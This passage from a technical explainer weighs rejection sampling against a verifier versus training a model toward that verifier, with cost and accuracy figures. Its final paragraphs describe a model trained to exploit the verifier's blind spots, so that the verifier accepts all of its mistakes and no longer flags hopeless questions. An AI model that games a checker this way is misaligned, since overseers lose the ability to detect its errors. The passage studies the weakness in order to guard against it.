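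Partial training can be worthwhile if the operator keeps the verifier. With β = 0.5, the ideal trained model is right only 61% of the time on its first draw, but the verifier accepts 67% of its answers. Rejection sampling from this model takes 1.49 draws on average and still reaches 83.7% accuracy, because training has not changed the proportions among accepted answers. Not counting the checking, the saved draws offset the training after about 317,000 queries.

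### What training gives up

With rejection sampling, an operator can set a lenient threshold for a casual question and a strict one for a medical question. Training builds one threshold into the model, and changing it requires more training or a verifier at the time of use. Similarly, if a developer discovers that the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, replacing the verifier immediately improves a resampling system, but a model trained with the old verifier has to be retrained.

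The original verifier also does little to help find the trained model's mistakes. If training reaches its optimum, the verifier accepts all of them, so detecting them requires a stricter threshold or a verifier with different weaknesses.

Finally, training removes the warning that repeated rejections give. In the mixed test set, a cap on draws lets rejection sampling abstain on many of the hopeless questions. A model trained to the optimum on those questions would answer all of them incorrectly on the first draw, and the verifier would accept every answer.
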